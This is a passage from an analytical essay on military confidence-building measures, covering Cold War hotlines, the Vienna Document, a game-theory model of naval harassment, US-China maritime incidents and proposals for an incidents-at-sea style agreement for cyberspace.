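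The 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours brought a similar mixture. In the *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), sent over the hotline on 23 October, Leonid Brezhnev complained that Israel had broken a ceasefire. It arrived in Washington at 12:36 p.m., and President Richard Nixon replied 34 minutes later. The following night, in the *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States both send troops to Egypt, and wrote that otherwise the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone. This message probably came through the Soviet embassy, because the surviving copy has no hotline marking and is among the papers on Henry Kissinger's dealings with the Soviet ambassador. Nixon recalled in his memoirs that words were no longer enough and that he wanted "even the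 shock of a military alert". That night, American forces around the world went to a higher state of readiness, DEFCON 3.

A better line would not have changed much here, because Brezhnev wanted Nixon to worry about Soviet intervention and Nixon wanted to alarm Brezhnev in turn. The hotline delivered messages quickly, but leaders still chose what to send and whether to send anything. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The two countries had hotlines for such emergencies, but Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that India did not use them and only acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that India fired the missile on purpose.

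### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Most of the messages nuclear powers need to send each other are too routine for a president to handle. In 1983 a working group led by senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, proposed permanent centres in Washington and Moscow. Their staff would keep watch around the clock, exchange information during incidents of nuclear terrorism and discuss nuclear doctrine. The two governments signed a narrower agreement on 15 September 1987. Some Americans suspected the Reagan administration of trimming the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations, but *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports suggesting that the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters.

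The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. Their main job is to send the notices that other agreements require. Under an agreement of 1988, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before testing an intercontinental missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The notice remains valid for four days in case of delays. Staff in Washington translate Russian notices at once and pass them to other agencies, so that the people who watch for missiles know to expect one. An agreement of September 1989 requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers every year. Since 2013 the two governments have also used the link between the centres for cyber incidents.

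In the first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that the number of messages proves little about safety, and they rely more on two incidents. One was on 11 September 2001, when the United States went to DEFCON 3 after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's line to Moscow was down, so the State Department sent a message through the centres explaining that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Washington had used the same level of alert to frighten Moscow in 1973, but this time it wanted to reassure the Russians and already had a channel for doing so.

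In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible American attack. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that a message through the Russian centre would have prevented the alarm. They are probably right, because the centre belonged to the defence ministry, but Norway was not a party to the agreement that set it up.

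The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, also signed in 1989, gave American and Soviet commanders radio frequencies, signals and set phrases for contacting each other directly, because soldiers and pilots who meet unexpectedly have no time to go through their capitals. Besides the rules on straying across borders, it committed both sides to preventing the harmful use of lasers and dangerous interference with each other's command networks.

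### From Helsinki to Vienna

Armies can give much longer notice than missile crews, since a large exercise takes months to plan. The Helsinki rule of 1975 required signatories to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops anywhere on their European territory. Countries whose territory extends beyond Europe, in practice the Soviet Union and Turkey, had to announce only those within 250 kilometres of a border. Writers often mistakenly apply this limit to all signatories. Hosts could invite foreign observers if they wished.

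At Stockholm in 1986 the same states doubled the notice period, roughly halved the threshold and extended the rules to all of Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Urals. They also made observation compulsory for the larger exercises and allowed inspections. According to the OSCE, the Stockholm measures remain the core of the Vienna Document, which participating states first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011.

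| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Threshold | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | At short notice, with no right of refusal | At short notice, plus visits to check the yearly data |

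Under Chapter III of the Vienna Document, a state worried about unusual, unannounced troop movements can ask the other state for an explanation, which that state should provide within 48 hours. If the answer does not satisfy the state that asked, it can call a meeting.

Under the Helsinki rules, the Soviet Union would not have had to tell Norway about an exercise with 20,000 troops and 400 tanks, starting on 1 September and held 200 kilometres from the Norwegian border, because the threshold was 25,000 troops. With 26,000 troops, it would have had to announce the exercise by 11 August and give its general purpose, the type and number of forces, the area and the approximate dates. It would not have had to announce the larger exercise if it had held it 300 kilometres from the border.

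Under the Vienna Document, Norway would already know about the original exercise from a calendar that states exchange the year before. By 21 July it would receive a notice listing the tanks and other heavy weapons, the dates and the boundaries of the area. It could then send observers. If they counted 700 tanks instead of 400, or saw field hospitals that an exercise would not need, Norway would have weeks or days to find out why. But if the host split the troops into three exercises under separate commanders, each with fewer than 7,000 troops and about 130 tanks, it would not have to announce any of them.

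Governments mostly complied with the Helsinki rules. The main exception was Zapad-81, an exercise the Soviet Union held in September 1981 while the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Poland's communist government. Moscow announced the exercise on time but left out the number of troops, about 100,000. The Reagan administration later told Congress that this broke the Soviet commitment. The omission may have been deliberate, since uncertainty about its size would have made the exercise more intimidating. Other governments could see that the notice was incomplete, but the Final Act gave them no way to send people to count the troops.

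### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO headquarters practised the procedures for firing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. On 26 September the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided on his own not to escalate the alert.

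In the best-known account, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov follow, Soviet officials then misread NATO's communications as a sign that it was ready to launch a real strike, and raised the readiness of their own forces. The main source for this account is a 1990 report by a board that advises the American president on intelligence. The government released the report in 2015. American leaders knew little of this Soviet anxiety at the time.

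Other historians doubt there was much of a scare. Simon Miles, who used archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that the Soviet bloc's intelligence services followed the exercise closely and knew what it was. In that case, the higher readiness was a precaution. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because an officer can recognise an exercise and still prepare in case it is cover for an attack. The evidence that some Soviet forces became more alert seems stronger than the evidence that anyone in the Kremlin expected war that week.

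On either account, the existing measures did not help. The Helsinki rules covered troop manoeuvres, but Able Archer consisted mainly of staff officers sending each other messages. The Vienna Document would not have covered it either, for the same reason. The hotline was available, but American leaders did not know they had anything to explain. Advance notice of nuclear command exercises might have reassured a nervous Soviet leadership, unless it already suspected NATO of using exercises to disguise an attack.

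### The build-up around Ukraine

In 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine's border, Ukraine used Chapter III of the Vienna Document to ask Russia for an explanation. Russia replied that it had no obligation to give one, but it let a Swiss team inspect areas around Voronezh and Belgorod (Rosa Hernández, *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, 2023). In early 2022, Russia stopped accepting inspections and data-checking visits, citing COVID-19.

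On 26 January 2022 Russian officials briefed the OSCE's military forum on an exercise that Russia was about to hold with Belarus. They said the numbers were below the threshold for advance notice, and nobody could check because inspections were suspended. A week later the Russian delegation dismissed talk of an invasion as "hysteria". Other states then invoked the procedures for reducing risks, but Russia attended none of the required meetings, and it invaded on 24 February. This account of the weeks before the invasion comes from a British statement to the forum in February 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*. Britain is not a neutral source, but the statement quotes the Russian briefings directly.

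Darilek had expected a refusal of inspections to serve as a warning, and Russia's refusals did look suspicious, especially alongside satellite pictures of the build-up. But the argument was only about surprise, and Russia invaded without that advantage. At most, the rules could give Ukraine and its supporters better reasons to prepare, and some governments still thought an invasion unlikely.

Russia then stopped supplying data about its forces. Konstantin Gavrilov, its chief delegate at the Vienna talks, announced this in a letter of 16 January 2023, according to European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). (Rosa Hernández gives the year as 2022, but the letter concerns data for 2023 and refers to events of late 2022.) Gavrilov pointed out that the Czech Republic had suspended its obligations towards Russia and that Ukraine had refused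 to take part in the exchange, and argued that both would still receive anything Russia supplied. The Russian foreign ministry told TASS that Ukraine's military might use the information.

This last point has some merit. A list of where units are based and what equipment they have is reassuring in peacetime, but in a war it helps the enemy choose targets. Ukraine had the same reason to withhold this information, and a better excuse, since it was the country under attack. But the argument does not justify Russia's conduct before the invasion, when it had stopped inspections and refused to explain its troop deployments.

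Most other states continued to take part, and by February 2023, 50 of the 57 had supplied their data, though Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine did so late. The document remains formally in force, but the Security and Human Rights Monitor (2024) described it as "not operational" amid the war. In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed modernising it, partly by replacing the exchange of old data with a shared, continually updated picture of military activity, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control and Diplomacy*. Russian delegate Yulia Zhdanova told Sputnik, in *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), that Moscow sees no independent role for the OSCE in any future conventional arms control arrangement.

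### What lasted when relations were bad

The direct lines between Washington and Moscow have held up much better than the European rules on exercises. In 2022, the first year of the war, the American centre received 891 notices from Russia under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and sent 1,182. In early March 2022 the two militaries also opened a line to keep their forces from clashing by accident. Russia stopped carrying out New START in February 2023 but went on announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. It warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. New START expired in February 2026. Neither side has accused the other of stopping its launch notices, which is the main reason Alberque and colleagues think both still send them. This evidence is thin, but each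 government would have good reason to complain if the other's notices ended.

A launch notice reveals little, since the other side's satellites and radars will probably detect the missile anyway. The notice also protects the sender from a mistaken response. Notices of troop movements can reveal a lot, and governments that plan to use the troops are the least willing to give them. The European rules therefore worked best among states with little to hide. In 1981 and 2022, they mainly gave other governments an early sign that something was wrong.

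More ambitious schemes for sharing information about missiles have done badly even in quieter times. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. The two governments argued for years over missile defence, funding and legal liability, and the centre never opened.

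## Why these measures depend on shared interests

Russia and the United States have gone on announcing missile launches to each other through the war in Ukraine, but they never opened the joint warning centre they agreed on in 2000, when they were on much better terms. A common explanation is that rivals keep up the measures that serve an interest they share and let the others lapse. This can easily become circular. If the only evidence of a shared interest is that an agreement worked, the explanation adds nothing. It needs conditions that somebody could check before the governments sign. Four seem to matter:

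- Both sides lose from an unwanted clash.
- Both can do without the risky conduct.
- Each can see what the other does.
- Each controls those who act for it.

Rivals need the first two conditions to have anything to agree on, and an agreement is unlikely to last without the other two. The American and Soviet navies of 1972 met all four fairly well.

### Common interests between enemies

Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that in the United States of the late 1950s, anyone who said enemies could have military interests in common risked sounding "soft on Communism". Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin nonetheless made this idea the starting point of their book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could find something to cooperate on, but Schelling and Halperin thought the two had strong reasons to cooperate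 in military policy itself, where the conflict seemed sharpest. Schelling argued in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) that war and preparation for war are not zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is not always the other's gain. If two destroyers collide because a helmsman misjudged a turn, both navies are worse off.

States that share an interest may still fail to act on it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of why. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

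Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain an advantage if only it built one, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memorandum recommended building, and did not mention that both sides might refrain.

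Game theorists call this situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by building weapons no matter what the other does, yet both would prefer that neither built them. Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from it, lose more if it breaks down, and have less to gain by cheating and less to lose by being cheated. It also helps if each expects the other to cooperate. Confidence-building measures mainly affect that expectation. They can show a government that its rival is holding back today, but they do not remove the rival's temptation to build.

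### A model of harassment at sea

A small model with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact. In each period, two navies decide whether to harass each other. A navy that harasses gains b, perhaps by spoiling an exercise or asserting a claim, and its victim loses c. Each navy that harasses adds p to the probability of a clash, in which each side would lose L. Each side's expected loss from a clash is pL if one navy harasses and 2pL if both do.

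If b is below pL, harassment is not worth the danger to the harasser, so each navy would hold back even without an agreement. If b is above c + 2pL, each navy would prefer mutual harassment to mutual restraint, so neither would want an agreement. Between these limits, both navies would gain from an agreement, but each would be tempted to break it. The table shows the result for each side in one period.

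| | b = 2, c = 1, pL = 1 | b = 5, c = 3, pL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither harasses | 0 | 0 |
| One harasses: result for the harasser | 2 − 1 = 1 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| One harasses: result for the victim | −1 − 1 = −2 | −3 − 0.5 = −3.5 |
| Both harass: result for each | 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 | 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 |

Mutual restraint is worth 0 in both cases. It is better than mutual harassment with the numbers on the left, where harassment is worth −1, but not with those on the right, where harassment is worth 1. Harassment on the right does three times as much harm to its victim, but the navies still have no reason to agree to restraint, because they value harassing each other so much and worry so little about a clash.

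The bargain on the left can last only if breaking it has consequences. Suppose the agreement ends for good once a navy is caught harassing, and each navy gives the next period 0.9 times the weight of the present one. A breach gains 1 now. If the other side detects it, both navies drop from 0 to −1 in every later period, a loss of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. Honouring the bargain is therefore the better choice if the chance of detection is at least 1 in 9, or about 11%, per period.

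This required chance of detection is low, but small changes in the assumptions raise it considerably. Ending an agreement permanently is a drastic penalty, and real navies complain and keep to the agreement. If the penalty is only two periods of mutual harassment, the chance of detection has to be about 58%. If the penalty is permanent but harassment is worth 2.5 instead of 2, the chance has to be one in three. If harassment is worth more than 2.8, even certain detection is not enough, although both sides would still prefer the agreement to their current situation. A breach also counts as detected only if the victim notices it, traces it to the other government and responds.

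### Danger as a bargaining tool

In the model, danger is only harmful, but Schelling saw that leaders can also use it to put pressure on an opponent. A leader cannot credibly threaten nuclear war over a minor provocation, but can make a credible threat by starting a confrontation that might get out of hand. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A pilot who flies too close to a carrier may be making such a threat on a small scale.

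A shared fear of war could also make rivals behave worse, which complicates the first condition. If both sides fear a clash, the side that hides its fear better has an advantage. Jervis points out in the 1978 article that when a breakdown in cooperation is the worst outcome for both, the game becomes Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not swerve. Tactics that suit this game include pretending not to understand the situation and tampering with communications.

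Griffiths (2010) argues in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, written for the US Naval War College, that even a government that provokes an incident on purpose needs events to unfold as it intended and the other side to read its signal correctly. According to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, President Kennedy's sense of urgency during the Cuban missile crisis came from fear of human error, not of Khrushchev's intentions. But this argument supports some measures better than others. A state that benefits from seeming reckless may want a hotline so that it can explain itself before an incident escalates too far, but it has less reason to accept a rule that makes its ships predictable.

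Making encounters safer can also weaken the case for restraint. If better signals halved pL in the first example, from 1 to 0.5, mutual harassment would give each navy 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, the same as restraint. Glenn Snyder called a similar effect of nuclear weapons the "stability-instability paradox". If neither side can win a nuclear war, neither can easily threaten one over a smaller quarrel, so smaller quarrels become safer to start. Jervis replies that violence at one level can escalate to another, and that most leaders know this. He is probably right about a confrontation over Berlin, but less obviously so about two ships jostling in the Barents Sea.

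### Conduct a state will not give up

The strategist Colin Gray subtitled his 1992 book *House of Cards* "Why Arms Control Must Fail". The American think tank NIPP (2026), which cites him, mocks academics who write as if hostile governments would limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. On this view, states give up only what they do not need, so they can reach agreements only where those agreements hardly matter.

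Conduct can be very dangerous without being very valuable, so the conclusion does not follow. The model treats danger and value as separate quantities, which matches what happened at sea. Crossing a carrier's bow while it was launching aircraft could have killed dozens of people, and it gained the Soviet navy little that it could not get by watching from farther away. The 1972 agreement left both navies free to follow and observe each other and restricted only how they did it. The objection is much stronger when obstruction is the purpose. In the Black Sea in 1988, the Soviet captains had to come close to the American ships to deny their right of passage.

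NIPP also complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out breaches because it wants to protect negotiations. If so, those breaches might as well have gone undetected. The annual naval reviews made such silence less likely, since officers came to them expecting complaints.

### When monitoring reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments so often refuse inspections that could deter cheating. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and its rival may respond by arming too or going to war. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. For example, inspectors who check that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base.

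If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the suspected state could let inspectors in everywhere. When monitoring also exposes other secrets, there may be no level of openness that satisfies both sides. States can avoid this problem only if each can watch the other well enough without its help. The 11% in the harassment model follows the same logic, since a bargain there needs only enough detection to outweigh the temptation.

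Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without any inspections, since nobody could build a battleship in secret. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so limits would have required inspectors, and the British government feared they would discover that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

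In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at the sites that mattered most to Saddam's safety. American officials took this as proof that it still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe there would have been an agreement and no war in 2003 if inspections had not threatened Saddam's safety, though this attributes a lot to one cause.

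Negotiators can sometimes limit the secrets that monitoring exposes. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The version agreed in 1987 focused on access to a single missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had also become less worried about inspections, because they had decided that their generals were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's argument, because they measure this risk largely by what officials said about it, and officials who dislike an agreement can always claim that monitoring would expose secrets.

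Rules about conduct in the open avoid most of this problem. A crew can see a destroyer cross its bow without an inspector's help, and filming the destroyer reveals nothing about the inside of a Soviet shipyard. Measures on land are more exposed to the problem. In 2023, for example, Russia complained that Ukraine could use Russian data on unit locations. Coe and Vaynman also expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and distinctive.

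### Agents a government cannot or will not control

Even the Soviet Union did not always meet the fourth condition. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet officer on the island shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. According to Jervis, this convinced Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article on rivalries of the 19th and 20th centuries, lists "problems of control" and imperfect intelligence among the uncertainties that complicate attempts to slow an arms race.

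No state has perfect control over its forces, but such an agreement doesn't require it, because rules can improve control. The Soviet captain who spoke to an American delegate in Leningrad in 1971 wanted an agreement because some of his navy's young commanders were hard to manage. Signing an agreement gives a navy a standard for training its officers, and the other side tells it when they fall short.

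Better training can help only if a government wants to control the people who act for it. A government may instead be glad to have them act at arm's length, because it benefits from their harassment of a rival and can deny having ordered it. The rival may then be unable to attribute the breach to any signatory.

### The proposed US-China agreement

From the 1990s onwards, officers and academics suggested that the United States and China should copy the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The two defence ministries took a smaller step in January 1998 with the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for yearly talks on the safety of their ships and aircraft but did not set rules of conduct like those in the 1972 agreement.

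On 23 March 2001, a Chinese frigate ordered the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, to leave waters in the Yellow Sea. On 1 April, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days until the American ambassador negotiated their release. Griffiths thinks it highly unlikely that either pilot took off intending to cause trouble, and finds no sign that the 1998 agreement helped prevent the collision or resolve it. Officials discussed the collision under the agreement in Guam that September and in Beijing in December.

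The encounters of 2009 were different. On 8 March, three Chinese government ships and two cargo ships (trawlers, according to Griffiths) surrounded the USNS Impeccable, which was towing underwater listening equipment in the South China Sea. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable, then halted in front of the Impeccable, forcing it to make an emergency stop. In May, two fishing boats came within 90 feet of another unarmed American surveillance ship, the USNS Victorious, whose crew used a water hose to ward them off.

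These incidents revived calls for an agreement modeled on the 1972 one. Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy, rejected such an agreement in 2011, saying, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who had worked at the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, made the fullest case against it in 2012.

His most important argument concerns the law of the sea. A country has rights over fish, oil and other resources in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. China holds that foreign military surveillance in its zone is a hostile act that it may forbid. The United States holds that any navy may operate and gather intelligence there without asking. Pedrozo says that the Chinese view has no legal basis. Tommy Koh, who presided over the conference that wrote the UN convention on the subject, said more cautiously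 that the text does not clearly settle the question, but that the negotiators generally understood it to permit military activities.

Whoever is right, the second condition fails here, because the United States would not give up surveillance and China would not stop trying to drive it away. Pedrozo expected China to use negotiations to demand minimum distances, as the Soviet Union had, but to measure them from its own territory. He expected it then to press for fewer American surveillance flights and voyages in its exclusive economic zone, until there were none. The Soviet Union and the United States had both wanted their ships to be free to sail anywhere. Pedrozo accepts that China might come to want the same freedom as its fleet began to operate further from home. China was already conducting military activities in other countries' zones.

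Pedrozo's point about civilian vessels is nearly as strong, and it bears on the fourth condition. Between 2005 and 2009 most of the interference came from ships and aircraft of China's oceanographic and fisheries agencies, which did not answer to the defence ministry, and after that from cargo ships and trawlers. A navy-to-navy agreement would have covered none of them. Pedrozo adds that Chinese air force pilots had meanwhile become much safer and more professional when intercepting American planes, and that confrontations between the two navies had become much rarer. In terms of the model, the death at Hainan may have taught both militaries that flying too close was not worth the danger, so that restraint was in their interest even without a treaty. The civilian boats let China keep up the pressure with less risk of shooting and less evidence of who had given the order. Pedrozo instead links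 the change of vessels to shifts in China's legal arguments, first about surveying and then about fisheries and the environment, though both explanations may be true.

The argument about status is weaker. Pedrozo did not want to treat the Chinese navy as an equal, which it "clearly" was not, and feared that the prestige would win it a bigger budget. He counted eleven American aircraft carriers to China's none, but China commissioned its first later that year, so the comparison was soon out of date. The objection is also strange because Pedrozo himself noted how much the Soviet navy had valued the prestige, which was one of the Soviets' reasons for keeping the agreement alive.

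He also argued that existing rules were sufficient and that China routinely broke them. China might well have broken a new agreement too, but if it routinely broke the existing rules, it is hard to see them as sufficient.

The two countries met the first and third of the four conditions, since neither wanted a fatal collision and American crews had the trawlers on video. They failed the second because of surveillance and the fourth because of civilian boats. One would expect them to agree on how warships communicate and little else, and this is roughly what happened. In April 2014, at a symposium in China, Pacific navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It gives captains standard signals and discourages mock attacks and similar conduct. It is voluntary and applies only to navies. China had opposed earlier versions that might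 have implied legal force. Pedrozo had recommended a forerunner of the code as an alternative to a treaty.

That December, American and Chinese ships practised the signals in a joint counter-piracy exercise in the Gulf of Aden, where they had no dispute. The code also applied in 2018, when a Chinese destroyer nearly hit the Decatur.

### Recognition and détente

One rival view is that these measures require only overlapping aims, not a shared interest. The Soviet navy wanted recognition as the equal of the American navy, while the Americans wanted their carriers left alone. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) makes a similar point about weapons treaties. States negotiate them to disarm, to make war less likely, or to gain an advantage, and American policymakers have usually pursued several of these aims at once, as the Nixon administration did when negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile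 Treaty of 1972.

This correction is fair, and it fits the four conditions, which require both sides to prefer restraint to mutual harassment, for whatever reason. Recognition can create a bargain where there was none. In the second example, suppose that belonging to the agreement is worth a further 2 to each navy in every period. Mutual restraint then beats mutual harassment by 2 to 1, and the bargain holds if the chance of detection is at least a half. But this works only if a navy can lose the recognition. Soviet officers received theirs again at each annual review, which may be why they took such care to repair relations in 1984. Recognition must also matter to both sides, unless the other side has its own reasons for restraint.

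The other rival view is that détente led the two governments both to sign agreements and to behave better from around 1972, and that neither the agreements nor the better behavior caused the other. Jervis held a similar view of the end of the Cold War. Obstacles to arms control that had seemed enormous under Brezhnev vanished under Gorbachev, and Jervis credited changes inside the Soviet Union more than skillful negotiating. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman also looks to domestic politics, arguing that uncertainty about a rival after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make an agreement possible even when the two countries are still competing.

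Both accounts are more convincing about when governments sign than about whether they comply. Lawrence Freedman describes an old argument for negotiating in normal times, which is that an understanding forced on both sides by a crisis may come too late or be too vague. If governments follow that advice, most agreements will date from calm periods, whatever later keeps them going. A friendlier mood is also hard to verify. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can prove their motives are peaceful without endangering themselves only when defensive weapons are distinguishable from offensive ones and neither kind has the advantage.

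Détente and shared interest also partly overlap as explanations. Better relations make harassment less rewarding and make each government care more about keeping the other's goodwill. In the first example, if the weight on the next period falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the bargain survives only if every breach is detected. A sharp decline in relations could therefore destroy an agreement that served both sides.

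Cases in which two countries had poor relations but shared interests, or the reverse, help show which of the two these measures depend on. In 1983 relations were terrible, but the Soviet navy still stopped interfering with the search for the Korean airliner when the Americans complained. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed their agreement in 1998, when the two governments were getting on fairly well, but it did not help in the Hainan incident three years later. Such cases are few and none is clear-cut, but they suggest that the measures depend more on shared interests than on détente.

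## Why cyber operations resist such rules

In September 2020 President Vladimir Putin offered to negotiate an agreement with the United States on preventing incidents in "the information space". He compared the proposed agreement to the Incidents at Sea Agreement (Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace*, 2021). Most Western officials and commentators dismissed the offer, but the comparison interested people who study cyber operations, meaning the use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's systems.

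In December 2021 the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies published *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (Bahney, Reiber and colleagues, 2021), a debate on whether the 1972 agreement could be a model for cyberspace. Benjamin Bahney, Jonathan Reiber and Brandon Williams argued that it was a poor model. Alexander Klimburg, the director of an initiative on the stability of cyberspace, wrote his paper without having seen theirs and argued that much of the agreement could carry over.

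### No high seas and no near misses

Bahney and colleagues' first argument is political. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to lower tensions. By 2021 several major arms control treaties had collapsed, and the United States, Russia and China had no common view of how cyber operations affect the risk of a major war. This explains why nobody was ready to sign an agreement. But Bahney and colleagues accept that political conditions change, and the 1972 agreement outlasted the détente that produced it. Their other arguments would apply even if relations improved.

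Cyberspace has no equivalent of the high seas, where both sides have a right to be, because every server and router is in some country's territory and belongs to someone. Hackers who enter a bank's computers without permission are trespassing from the start. The bank wants them out altogether, whereas the captain of an aircraft carrier only wants the other ship to keep its distance.

Hackers also have no equivalent of a near miss at sea. Careless captains can cause a deadly collision, but two intruders on the same network will probably pass each other without damaging anything. Hackers do not threaten each other by showing off their malware (harmful software), as a ship's crew might by aiming a gun. Bahney and colleagues knew of no case in which military hackers had threatened another country's strategic weapons, and they thought cyber operations were unlikely to lead to nuclear war by accident.

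Finally, Bahney and colleagues argue that such an agreement would address the wrong problem. Americans were complaining about Chinese theft of commercial secrets, North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures, Russian interference in elections, and Russia's tolerance of ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data and demand payment. None of these resulted from a misunderstanding, and neither did the Black Sea collisions of 1988. Bahney and colleagues wanted governments to settle what states may do to each other at all, and thought existing channels were good enough for that.

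### Klimburg's version of the 1972 agreement

Klimburg ruled out a purely US-Russian agreement for now, partly because it would give Putin the status of an equal. He suggested a non-binding text among many states, perhaps the members of the OSCE, and went through the 1972 agreement to see what the new text might contain.

| 1972 agreement | Klimburg's cyber version |
|---|---|
| Define ships and aircraft | Define harmful effects, and avoid defining "cyber weapons" |
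| Follow the international collision regulations | Follow the eleven norms of state behaviour that a UN expert group agreed in 2015 |
| Do not simulate attacks | Do not leave files in critical infrastructure that have no use for intelligence |
| Do not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge | Do not probe networks so heavily that defenders expect an attack |
| Do not manoeuvre in busy waters | Do not train or operate in ways that disrupt civilian services |
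| Do not embarrass ships under surveillance | Do not spy in ways that force the victim to harm itself or others |
| Take care when flying near ships | Do not interrupt undersea cables or satellite links while spying on them |

At sea, "embarrassing" another ship means forcing it into evasive action that may be dangerous. Klimburg compares this to forcing a foreign ministry to disconnect from the internet to remove a spy's software, leaving citizens who urgently need help unable to reach it.

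Bahney and colleagues have the better argument about the high seas, because the computers that cyber forces operate on are subject to territorial sovereignty. Klimburg's claim that these forces often operate in a domain that territorial sovereignty does not bind is true only of the data, which crosses many borders. States could still in principle agree on how intruders in their networks should behave, since they already tolerate so much intrusion. Governments constantly spy on each other's networks, and the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, holds that peacetime cyber espionage is not in itself illegal.

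Klimburg is more convincing about near misses. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian state hackers, spread far beyond Ukraine, its main target. According to Zabierek and colleagues, it reached computers in more than 60 countries and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Its victims included Rosneft, an oil company that the Russian state controls. The attack was unlike aiming a weapon at another navy's ship, but it was careless and hurt bystanders, and preventing such harm is much of the purpose of rules of the road.

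The weak point in Klimburg's argument is enforcement. He thinks such an agreement would not need clear attribution, meaning proof of who carried out an act and whether a government ordered it. But American and Soviet officers could argue usefully every year because they knew which ship had crossed the other's bow. The UN norms are also a weaker basis for an agreement than the collision regulations, which specify which way a helmsman should turn. According to Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), the norms often lack clarity and practical guidance for the people who carry out operations.

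### What notices and observers would give away

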